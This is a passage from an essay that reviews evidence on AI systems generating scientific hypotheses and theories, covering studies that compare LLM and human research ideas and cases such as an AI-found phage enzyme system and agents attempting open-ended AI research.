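Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) reported the test in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. They chose a question whose answer was unpublished because confirming a new hypothesis can take decades. In Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Costa calls the machine's main hypothesis "a mirror" of results that took the team several years. Penadés said the other four hypotheses also made sense and his group had started work on one it had never considered.

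### How much the earlier papers gave away

The system's input included the team's own 2023 paper, whose title said that this family of islands "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", so the system didn't have to come up with the idea of stolen tails. In 2023 the researchers thought that an island could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use tails from outside the cell.

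Given that paper, the argument is short. The islands take tails from phages, tails determine which bacteria a particle can enter, and the islands are found in many species, so they probably use tails from many phages. Penadés said, "Everything was already published, but in different bits," and credited the system with putting the bits together.

The human researchers had all the information the system had, and more, but did not see the answer at first. This may be because they believed the tails had to come from the same cell, while the system either missed this restriction or gave it little weight. If so, the system benefited from not relying on an expert assumption, though this could as easily be a disadvantage when the assumption is correct.

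The contrast between two days and several years is misleading, because the researchers spent much of their time on experiments that the machine did not do. They had to show that the particles form, that the tails come from other species and that the hybrids deliver DNA. A fair comparison would require knowing how long the team took to think of the idea, which nobody recorded.

The ranking is the more impressive part of the result. Suppose a specialist who had read the same papers could list ten reasonable explanations, one of them correct. Five picked at random would include the correct one half the time, but one random pick would be correct only a tenth of the time. Putting the right answer first is decent evidence of judgement, but one question is too little to tell how often the system would do it again. Some of the people who reported the success worked for Google, which built the system.

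The AI's proposal was a good hypothesis, but not yet a theory. It makes a single claim about one family of islands, and experiments had already confirmed it. A theory would also explain why these islands make heads and borrow tails, and predict which other genetic parasites should do the same. Perhaps a parasite gains most by borrowing whichever part determines its host, because it can then enter the same hosts as that part's owners. This idea would apply to parasites that nobody has studied yet, and biologists could model when such borrowing is advantageous.

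### Repeats in the DNA of giant viruses

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, describes a search by AI agents for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why they wanted to use agents. Sequence databases double in size about every four years. Ordinary search programs sort genes by features chosen in advance, so they overlook genes that are unusual in other ways. A human expert would notice these genes but cannot read billions of sequences.

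According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the team gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The search ran for 21.5 hours over 949 agent sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

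The find came from a side path. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before it filed a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and has three parts:

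- a reverse transcriptase
- a partner gene beside it
- a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters of DNA long

The row of repeats resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the row stores the guide sequences that direct an enzyme to its target. ART has none of the cas genes found near the row in CRISPR systems. Constantin reports that only a few known systems share ART's combination of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

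Anthropic's scientists found that phages copy the ART array into distinct short RNAs. In published data on one phage, these made up up to 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array probably has a function. Nobody has shown that the system edits genes, and Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. They also do not know what the system does for the phage.

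ART is a new object, like the pulsar that Bell Burnell noticed as scruff on her charts, but the way the agent found it is relevant to theorising. ChatGPT-4 had missed anomalies in Ding and Li's test, and BACON never worked with raw data. This agent left its list of candidates, looked at the raw DNA letters and recognised that something in them was strange. Yoon and colleagues linked this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, so the skill may be specific to repeats.

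### Whether others had seen it first

Several biologists thought Anthropic had claimed too much when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a "Claude-led discovery". MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), reported on a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin says systems like Claude are "really good at grunt work" when experts direct them, and notes that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more favourable and thought the finding intriguing enough to investigate further.

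How much the experts directed the work depends partly on the phase. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compared the company's announcement with its technical report. The announcement limited the scientists' part to the first prompt and the laboratory work, but the report describes a second phase, after the search, in which its authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. People had also chosen the enzyme family, bacterial reverse transcriptases, and had good reason to expect to find something there because these enzymes often sit beside partner genes and working RNAs.

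Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a more damaging objection. He said his team had first come across these enzymes in 2022, had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that material. He said he could not prove this, and thought it more likely that human direction and earlier knowledge had played a larger part than Anthropic admitted. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew of these systems.

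Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and its biology team had no access to them. It had acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Since Mestre's work is unpublished, outsiders cannot compare the two findings, and neither side has produced evidence that settles the dispute.

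The find's value for a forecast depends mainly on whether the information leaked. If Claude found the repeats independently, it noticed in a day something that had interested a specialist team for years. That would be good evidence of ability even if the team was first, but the find would be evidence of very little if Mestre's notes had somehow reached the model. Anthropic's denial makes a leak less likely, but a search by a model whose training ended before Mestre's team began using Claude would be more convincing.

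### How CRISPR went from a pattern to a theory

The history of CRISPR shows how far ART is from a theory. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka noticed evenly spaced repeats beside a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*, and wrote that they did not know their function. In 2005 Francisco Mojica's group in Spain compared the stretches of DNA between such repeats with known sequences. Some matched phages, and bacteria with a match seemed to resist that phage. Mojica proposed that the repeats were part of an immune system that stores pieces of DNA from past infections.

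This was abduction of the kind Peirce described, and experiments supported the hypothesis two years later. Researchers at the food company Danisco exposed bacteria to phages and found new pieces of phage DNA in the survivors. When they added or removed these pieces, the bacteria gained or lost resistance.

In 2009 Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf argued that CRISPR was a true case of the inheritance of acquired characteristics, an idea that most biologists had long ago rejected. A bacterium that survives an attack changes its own DNA in response, and its descendants inherit the protection. Koonin and Wolf connected this molecular mechanism to a general account of how populations adapt.

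Researchers know roughly as much about ART as they knew about CRISPR in 1987, though they also have some RNA measurements for ART. Mojica proposed his hypothesis about CRISPR eighteen years after the repeats were first seen, partly because researchers had so few phage sequences to compare. They now have vastly more, so a hypothesis about ART could come much sooner, and Claude could well propose it. If Claude did so before anyone had done the decisive experiment, that would be much stronger evidence of its ability to theorise than its noticing the repeats was.

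### AI in models of evolution

Evolutionary biologists mostly use AI to analyse data, as cosmologists do. Population geneticists, for example, simulate thousands of populations with known histories, such as the recent spread of a useful gene or a sharp fall in population size. They train a neural network to identify these histories from the simulated genomes and then apply it to real ones. Biologists who study how species form use similar methods to investigate whether two species kept interbreeding as they diverged.

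These networks can detect traces that older statistics miss, but they select among histories that people have simulated with equations from Kimura's time or earlier. This is selective abduction, like a doctor's diagnosis. If a population's real history were not among the simulations, the network would still assign it the closest match. Recognising that none of them fits would be closer to theorising. Work on kin selection has a similar limit, since the experiments with evolving robots that supported Hamilton's rule tested an existing theory.

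To study the distant past, biologists often need to identify related proteins whose sequences have changed so much that they are hard to match. Proteins keep their shapes longer than their sequences, so researchers can look for relatives by comparing the shapes that AlphaFold predicts. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how Jennifer Doudna and colleagues used this method to find unknown members of the Cas13 family of CRISPR enzymes and trace the family's history. Other groups have used predicted shapes to look for relatives of our own proteins in Asgard archaea, the microbes thought to be closest to the ancestor of complex cells. Such a match can support one account of how complex cells arose over another, but people proposed those accounts.

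As of early December 2026, no general theory of evolution that originated with an AI system was widely known. One could exist unnoticed, since biologists took little notice of Hamilton's papers for about ten years after he published them.

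## Direct comparisons of machine and human theories

Few researchers produce a famous theory, so the fact that no machine has done so is weak evidence of how machines compare with ordinary scientists. Since 2024, several groups have compared machines and people directly. Some gave people and LLMs the same question, and others asked experts to judge what LLMs proposed.

### Ideas that lost ground when tested

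In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared research ideas from experts and an LLM agent in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts who did not know which ideas came from the agent rated its ideas as more novel than the human ones. They also found the agent's ideas more exciting on average and expected them to work better.

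In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 human ideas and 24 machine ideas, assigned at random. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they wrote up the results as short papers. Another 58 experts scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

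Before anyone tried the ideas, the machine's scored 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ones scored 4.83. After people tried them, the machine's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. Novelty scores fell from 5.78 to 4.73 for the machine's ideas and stayed at 4.9 for the human ideas. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but 43 projects were too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The machine's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four measures used in both rounds.

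The experts' first scores predicted the later ones poorly. Among the machine's ideas, those first rated most exciting even tended to score lower for excitement after the experiments. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so scores may fall by a very different amount for current systems. But a better model would not remove the experts' difficulty in judging untested ideas. Most of the ideas were also methods, which makes them closer to designs than to theories.

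### One question for 73 people and 25 models

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues came closer to testing theory generation in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026). They asked 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 LLMs to explain why some academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality and others do not.

The researchers collected about 80,000 papers for the question on race and 95,000 for the one on gender. They described each paper by 13 features, including its field, the number of authors, the estimated share of authors who were women or Asian, and how often recent news and research had mentioned inequality. They counted a paper as discussing inequality if its title or abstract contained a phrase from a list.

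Everyone answered the same survey:

1. They chose the five features they thought were most strongly associated with discussing inequality, and said whether each made it more or less likely.
2. They wrote a theory to explain their choices and drew a diagram of causes and effects.
3. They chose and explained three interactions, which are pairs of features where the effect of one depends on the other. There were 78 possible pairs.
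4. After doing this for both race and gender, they saw the actual results and could revise their theories.

The actual results came from machine-learning models that Li and colleagues fitted 1,000 times to different parts of the data. They scored each set of five choices by its cosine similarity to the correct set, which here comes to:

accuracy = (correct features with the right direction − correct features with the wrong direction) / 5

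Someone who named three of the correct features but got the direction of one wrong would score (2 − 1)/5, or 0.2. A perfect answer scores 1. For interactions, the formula divides by three. The table shows each group's average score and the score for its pooled answers.

| Task | Average person | Average LLM | Pooled people | Pooled LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
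| Gender, features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, interactions | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, interactions | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average LLM did significantly better than the average person on gender features and race interactions, and the two did equally well on the other tasks.

The scores on race are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues treat zero as the score for guessing, which is right if the guesser also picks directions at random. But all five correct associations on race were positive, so someone who picked five features at random and called them all positive would score 5/13, or 0.38, on average. Neither group showed much skill by that standard. The same strategy would score only 0.23 on gender, where both groups did far better.

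The LLMs' biggest success, on race interactions, should also be interpreted cautiously. In the survey, the same three interactions, with the same directions, were correct for both race and gender. In two of them, recent attention to inequality, in research or in the news, had a stronger effect on papers in social science. A theorist who understood why this was true of race would probably have expected it of gender too, yet the LLMs' average score dropped from 0.400 on race to about zero on gender. In the third, having more female authors made less difference in social science. Every human and machine that chose this interaction for gender got its direction wrong.

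People and LLMs also both made the mistake of treating the two topics as separate. The share of female authors was one of the best predictors of whether a paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 contributors chose it and correctly predicted the direction of the relationship.

Only 17 of the 73 people had published on racial or gender inequality, and many of the students worked in fields such as operations management or computing. The LLMs did significantly better than the 17 specialists on gender features and race interactions. The specialists scored higher on gender interactions (0.118 against −0.013), but that gap could be due to chance. None of the differences between the LLMs and the 13 professors was significant, but with so few professors, the comparison could have missed a real difference. By this measure, LLMs from about the first half of 2026 were roughly as good as the experts.

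### Why the human crowd did better

The human crowd beat the LLM crowd on race features even though the average person and the average LLM scored almost the same. This advantage remained when Li and colleagues compared crowds of equal size. To pool the answers, they averaged everyone's choices, so a feature that many people chose got more weight. Because every contributor chose the same number of features, the scoring rule implies that:

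crowd accuracy = average individual accuracy / √(average similarity of the members' answers)

The average similarity covers all pairs of members, including each member paired with themselves, and identical answers have a similarity of 1. On race features, it was about 0.50 for people and 0.77 for LLMs. Pooling therefore multiplied accuracy by 1.42 for people and 1.14 for LLMs. It helped people more because their mistakes differed and partly cancelled, while the LLMs tended to make the same mistakes.

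The formula also means that if two groups have the same average accuracy, the one whose members disagree more must get the higher pooled score. The crowd result is therefore not independent evidence of human ability.

Nobody can average two explanations of the horizon problem in this way, but variety still helps theorists because a varied group is more likely to include someone with the right idea. Suppose each of 25 theorists has a 5% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, compared with 5% if they all propose the same theory.

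The written human theories were also more varied than the LLM theories. Li and colleagues used software to represent each theory's meaning as 3,072 numbers, then measured the distances between theories. On average, two human theories were 2.2 times as far apart as two LLM theories. When they looked for clusters, at least 92% of the LLM theories on each task fell into a single cluster, compared with 10–32% of the human theories.

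The choice of LLMs probably explains part of this. Fourteen of the 25 came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and some were the same model with different settings, whereas the people came from many disciplines. The distances don't measure whether the unusual human theories were good.

### Elaborate theories and higher ratings

Two professors rated samples of the theories without knowing who or what had written them, and GPT-5.5 rated all 784. They scored clarity, causal reasoning, depth, creativity and persuasiveness from 1 to 10. Both the human judges and GPT-5.5 gave higher scores to the LLM theories than to those written by students, professors and specialists. GPT-5.5 rated the LLM theories about two and a half points higher than the human ones, even after adjusting for the theories' complexity. Versions of GPT-5.5 had written some of the theories, but its ratings agreed closely with those of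 the human judges (a correlation of 0.82), so bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The LLMs wrote much more elaborate theories than people did. Their explanations were 270–300 words long, compared with about 125 for people's. A typical LLM diagram had seven causal paths and five factors that were not in the data, such as how much interest a topic attracts. A typical human diagram had five paths and two such factors. Theories with more paths got higher ratings from GPT-5.5, but the LLMs and people who proposed them did not make more accurate predictions. Li and colleagues call the complexity of the LLMs' theories partly "ornamental".

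The order of the survey may help explain why complexity and accuracy were unrelated. Contributors chose the features first and wrote the theory afterwards, so they could add any number of steps to the explanation without changing a prediction. Phillips complains about this kind of theorising in cell biology, where the model appears in the last figure. The accuracy scores measure how well people and LLMs chose features, but only weakly test whether their explanations were right. Li and colleagues also asked for ways to test each theory and plan to report on those in another paper.

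They found that people achieved more accuracy for each path or word in their theories. This favours people less than it seems to, because if complexity has no effect on accuracy, whoever writes the simplest theories will have the best ratio of accuracy to complexity.

People may also have put in less effort. They spent a median of just over two hours on a 34-question survey, and completing it earned them authorship of the paper whether or not their predictions were right. A specialist with a month and a reason to care might have written a much better theory, but so might an LLM with a month of computing time.

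### Revising after errors

After seeing the results, the LLMs revised their theories more than people did. The average distance between the first and second versions was 42% greater for LLMs. People made larger changes when their predictions had been less accurate, but the size of an LLM's changes was almost unrelated to its accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the LLMs may have been writing a fresh answer to a longer prompt rather than correcting an earlier belief.

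Theorists need to know which part of a theory an error affects. When the first version of inflation failed, Linde dropped the supercooling but kept the exponential expansion. The LLMs tended to add to their theories instead. Their diagrams grew from about 6.7 causal paths to 8.4, while the human diagrams stayed the same size. A theory that grows after every unexpected result can end up fitting anything. However, distance between texts is a crude measure of revision, because an LLM that reworded the same theory would seem to have revised it.

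### Hypotheses from scientists' own puzzles

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, used a far larger group of experts. They collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. An LLM extracted each paper's puzzle, some background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded cases where the puzzle or background came too close to repeating a hypothesis, then asked 26 LLMs to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

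Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists to judge the LLMs' hypotheses for the scientists' own papers. Of these, 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in age, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, though their opinions of AI could still have differed. Each scientist saw five hypotheses and rated, from 1 to 9, how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was and how willing they were to pursue it.

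The ratings were mostly in the middle of the scale. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so the ratings do not show whether the LLMs' hypotheses were as good. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses they rated came from AI.

The survey is more informative about what scientists want from a hypothesis. They were more willing to pursue one that resembled their own work. A one-point rise in a hypothesis's probability of being true increased their willingness by 0.31 points, while a one-point rise in novelty or feasibility increased it by only about 0.12. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they did not rate them worse. A panel with these preferences could easily undervalue a bold theory, whether a human or a machine proposed it.

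Bao and colleagues found less evidence of sameness than Li and colleagues. LLMs that answered without first reasoning at length tended to produce similar hypotheses, but reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the human authors'. The two studies probably differ because Bao and colleagues measured variety across many different puzzles, whereas Li and colleagues compared many answers to the same question. A model can respond very differently to two puzzles and still give the same answer to each as other models do. Variety among answers to the same question matters more in a field like cosmology, where everyone faces the same few puzzles.

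### Predicting that nothing will happen

Bao and colleagues found that LLMs rarely propose null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. The human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every LLM did so even less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the LLMs did. Giving the models more of each paper's introduction did not close the gap, and neither did letting an agent search the web.

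The likely cause is that scientists often don't publish failed experiments, so LLMs are trained on far more text about effects that exist than about effects that don't.

This could be a serious handicap for a theorist, because some important theories are largely claims that something has no effect. Kimura proposed one, the theory of neutral mutations, when many biologists expected natural selection to explain nearly everything. A system that rarely considers the possibility of no effect would be unlikely to think of such a theory.

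The comparison is somewhat unfair to the LLMs, however. Many authors had preliminary results before they wrote down their hypotheses, and a scientist who has already seen a null result can easily predict one. People could also ask a model to consider null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting would be enough, but the evidence they cite concerns LLMs as judges. When they encouraged the judges to use the ends of the rating scale, the scores hardly spread out.

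### A model of what experts like

If LLMs could judge hypotheses as experts do, researchers could evaluate machine theories cheaply. Bao and colleagues tested three LLMs, and none produced ratings that correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The LLMs rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. They also rated LLM hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own; Gemini 2.5 Flash gave average novelty ratings of 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), earlier work found that LLM-written reviews give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

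The researchers then trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. It learned to give each hypothesis a score, s, so that:

probability that the scientist prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

When two scores are equal, each item in the pair has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that probability to 73%. On new pairs in biology, the version trained for that field picked the scientist's choice 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability of being true. The best existing models of this kind scored close to the 50% expected by chance.

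Bao and colleagues point out that this is better than the 61% agreement they found between reviewers at academic conferences. But those reviewers judged whole papers, mostly in computing, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

A model like this could help filter hypotheses, but it learns which ones experts prefer before anyone has tested them. Si and colleagues found that such preferences predicted results poorly. Training an LLM to score well with this model might produce theories that appeal more to experts but are no more likely to be correct.

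### Predictions checked against later papers

Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, checked machine theories against later research rather than relying on opinion. Their system, Theorizer, starts with a question about AI or NLP and finds up to 100 relevant papers. A cheap model extracts the important results from each paper. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, uses these results to write theories, then criticises and revises the theories. Each theory consists of laws, with the conditions under which each law should hold and the evidence for it.

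The researchers asked 100 questions and obtained 2,856 theories. They told Theorizer to aim for accuracy in some cases and novelty in others. For comparison, they had GPT-4.1 write theories from memory, without the papers. The theories could draw on research up to June 2025. Another LLM worked out what each law predicted and looked for evidence in papers from the following six months. If a law predicted that a technique would improve translation, for example, a paper counted only if it reported results with and without the technique.

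| Aim | Source | Tested predictions supported | Laws with any later evidence | GPT-4.1's own estimate of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% | 79% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 51% | 83% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% | 67% |
| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 16% | 76% |

Asking for novelty made the predictions much less reliable, which fits Uzunoglu and colleagues' account of bold guesses. When Theorizer aimed for accuracy, about nine of its tested predictions were right for every one that was wrong. When it aimed for novelty, about three were right for every two that were wrong. GPT-4.1 was far too confident in its novel laws. Reading the papers helped most with these laws, although it made the system almost seven times as expensive to run.

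Giving GPT-4.1 papers to read also made its theories more varied. When the researchers asked it the same question repeatedly, it soon produced almost nothing but duplicates when working from memory, but fewer duplicates when it had papers.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because nobody asked human researchers to make predictions on the same questions. Researchers also tend to publish positive results, so the literature will usually support a law stating that some technique helps. Most of the novel laws had no test, and the 34% figure is based on only 34 laws. Most theories contained only one or two laws, so many were closer to a hypothesis than to a connected set of claims.

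### What the measures would have made of inflation

Guth's 1980 paper would have done very differently on each of these measures. Experts would probably have rated it highly for novelty and excitement. Its score would then have fallen because of the bubble problem, much as the scores of the machine ideas in NLP fell once researchers tried them. A search of the next six months of papers would have found no observations that tested it, so Theorizer's method would have counted it as neither right nor wrong. Li and colleagues' test could not have included it, because the idea it introduced was not on anyone's list of features.

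Raters can at least assess a theory like Guth's, but they reward good writing and length and can mistake a borrowed idea for a new one. Checking predictions avoids these problems but favours cautious theories in fields that publish quickly. None of the measures gives much credit for the range of things a theory explains, which is a large part of what made inflation and kin selection valuable. Guth's inflation solved two puzzles with one mechanism, and Hamilton's kin selection applied to monkeys, rabbits and moths. A judge who scored each prediction of such a theory separately could miss that they all came from one idea.

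### From language research to the early universe

Almost none of this evidence comes from cosmology. Si and colleagues and Jansen and colleagues studied AI and NLP, and Li and colleagues studied academic writing. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, the site where cosmologists post their preprints, partly because LLMs have probably trained on its contents. About 3% of their biology papers (some 2,500) are in evolutionary biology, but they did not report results for that field separately.

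Results in social science may not carry over to other fields. Scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues rated LLM hypotheses in social science as slightly less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than those in biology, medicine or chemistry. If these ratings reflect the quality of the hypotheses, LLMs might compare better with experts in the natural sciences than they did in Li and colleagues' study.

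Cosmology could also suit LLMs because any new theory has to agree with a large body of established equations. Current models are extremely good at the calculations this requires, and could reject many bad ideas before showing them to anyone. A theory about why academics write about inequality has no comparable equations to satisfy, so its author can freely add another causal path.

On the other hand, a cosmologist has no list of 13 features to choose from. Tests also take longer in cosmology. An NLP researcher can try an idea in about a hundred hours, and a useful test of a prediction may appear within months, whereas tests of cosmic inflation had to wait for satellites. LLMs have had far more opportunity to learn from the quick feedback in fields like NLP than from the slow feedback in cosmology.

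Li and colleagues suggest that a variety of theories may matter less in physics than in social science, because many problems in physics have a single right answer. But physicists still have to find that answer, and if 25 LLMs all favoured the same explanation of the Hubble tension, they would be little better than a single LLM.

Evolutionary biology is more like the problem Li and colleagues set, because biologists often have to infer causes from patterns in data they did not produce by experiment. The test Li and colleagues used might therefore be a fair guide to how well an LLM could use a list of facts about each species to predict, say, which birds help at their relatives' nests. But Hamilton had no such list, and many of the measurements biologists needed to test his idea took years of fieldwork.

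## Choosing questions and discarding weak ideas

Everyone in Li and colleagues' comparison received the question, the data and the list of features from somebody else. Scientists usually have to find these for themselves, and many physicists think machines are bad at this. Their argument is:

1. Proposing a good theory takes research judgement, which is skill in choosing questions, telling promising ideas from weak ones and knowing when to abandon a line of work.
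2. AI systems have much less of this skill than experts do.
3. Practice at problems that other people have posed does not supply it.
4. So AI systems will not match experts at theory generation, however well they calculate.

When used as a forecast, this argument also assumes that machines cannot acquire judgement in some other way. People who make it seldom defend that assumption, and some reject it.

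### The parts of research judgement

A system could be good at some parts of judgement and bad at others:

- Choosing a question means finding one that matters and that current methods might answer. Guth did this when he decided that the uniformity of the sky needed explaining.
- Simplifying a question means leaving out detail until somebody can solve what remains, without losing the thing that needs explaining.
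- Ranking ideas means deciding which deserves the first month of work, before anyone knows whether any of them is right.
- Abandoning a failing line means recognising that the idea itself is at fault. Kepler gave up a circular orbit for Mars because it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width. He could have blamed the observations, but he knew how accurate Brahe was.

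John Sous, a physicist who worked on the audit by Ansari and colleagues, accepts that models are very good at solving problems that have already been posed. But he writes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that the hardest part of physics is mostly deciding which calculations matter.

In 1982 experimenters cooled a thin layer of electrons close to absolute zero in a strong magnetic field. The field leaves the electrons a limited number of places at the lowest energy, and when they filled one-third of those places they formed a state that nobody had predicted. So many electrons, all repelling one another, were far beyond any computer. In 1983 Robert Laughlin guessed the wavefunction, the formula from which physicists calculate how likely each arrangement of the electrons is:

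wavefunction = (product of (zᵢ − zⱼ)^m over all pairs) × e^(−(sum of |z|²)/4)

Each z is an electron's position in the layer, written as a complex number in units that depend on the field. The factor for a pair is zero when the two electrons meet, so they tend to stay apart, which lowers the energy of their repulsion. A wavefunction for electrons must change sign when two of them swap positions, so m has to be odd. The share of places filled is 1/m. With m = 3, the formula describes the new state with no adjustable parameters left.

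Laughlin found that his formula agreed closely with exact solutions for a few electrons. It also implied that disturbances in the layer carry one-third of an electron's charge, which experimenters confirmed in 1997.

Sous's other example concerns magnets. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, its response to an outside field grows as a power, γ, of how close it is to that temperature. Nobody could calculate γ exactly in three dimensions, but in four it is simply 1. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher treated the number of dimensions as 4 − ε, as if it could vary continuously. For the simplest magnets this method gives:

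γ ≈ 1 + ε/6 + 25ε²/324

They then set ε to 1 to return to three dimensions. The result, 1.24, matches the best modern value to two decimal places, even though 1 is not small.

Both simplifications were hard to find but quick to test. A machine could try thousands of candidate wavefunctions and keep those that match exact solutions for a few electrons. It would be harder to automate Laughlin's decision to look for a formula when the obvious plan was to improve the approximations.

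### Agents on two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly than the physics benchmarks do. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as conference reviewers would. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. One question was how to control the personas that LLMs adopt. The other was how to design a detector that warns when a model's input tables no longer resemble its training data.

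Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use, rented processors and access to the web. The graders gave the persona paper a 2 (reject) and the detector paper a 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6.

Opus 4.8 did the engineering almost without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in the machines it rented. Its opening ideas were also good, and the graders said they resembled their own early approaches. But it handled them badly. In the detector project, it rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, using small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

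The agents therefore dropped their most ambitious ideas too soon and kept weak ones too long. A separate AI reviewer repeatedly told them that the drafts were not good enough, and noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer had listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They also relied too much on a more lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Neither agent started again, though both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

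Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset, but its experiments were also too small and it contributed nothing new. It used its whole budget in just over two days.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time. NeurIPS, where both human teams had submitted, rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so a rejection alone doesn't show that an agent is worse than the typical researcher, though scores of 1 and 2 suggest that these agents were.

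The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. The agents had days to work, while the human teams had months, and a software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five times. The agents also had to submit a paper, so an agent with no good result could not report that instead. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced the work. Some of their co-authors thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had become stuck on an early conclusion.

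The logs are more informative than the grades because they show where the work went wrong. They provide evidence about how the agents ranked and abandoned ideas, but not about how they would choose a question, because people had done that for them.

Newer models seem to have some of the same weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra showed lapses of physical intuition in *FrontierPhysics*, and in Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research, but they plan to run more papers with newer models.

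### Supervising Claude through a physics paper

In an account that Anthropic published in March 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He himself chose a problem fit for a second-year graduate student, with a clear goal and established methods, so that he could tell when Claude went wrong. He gave Claude only written instructions, and did not edit its files or show it any calculations of his own.

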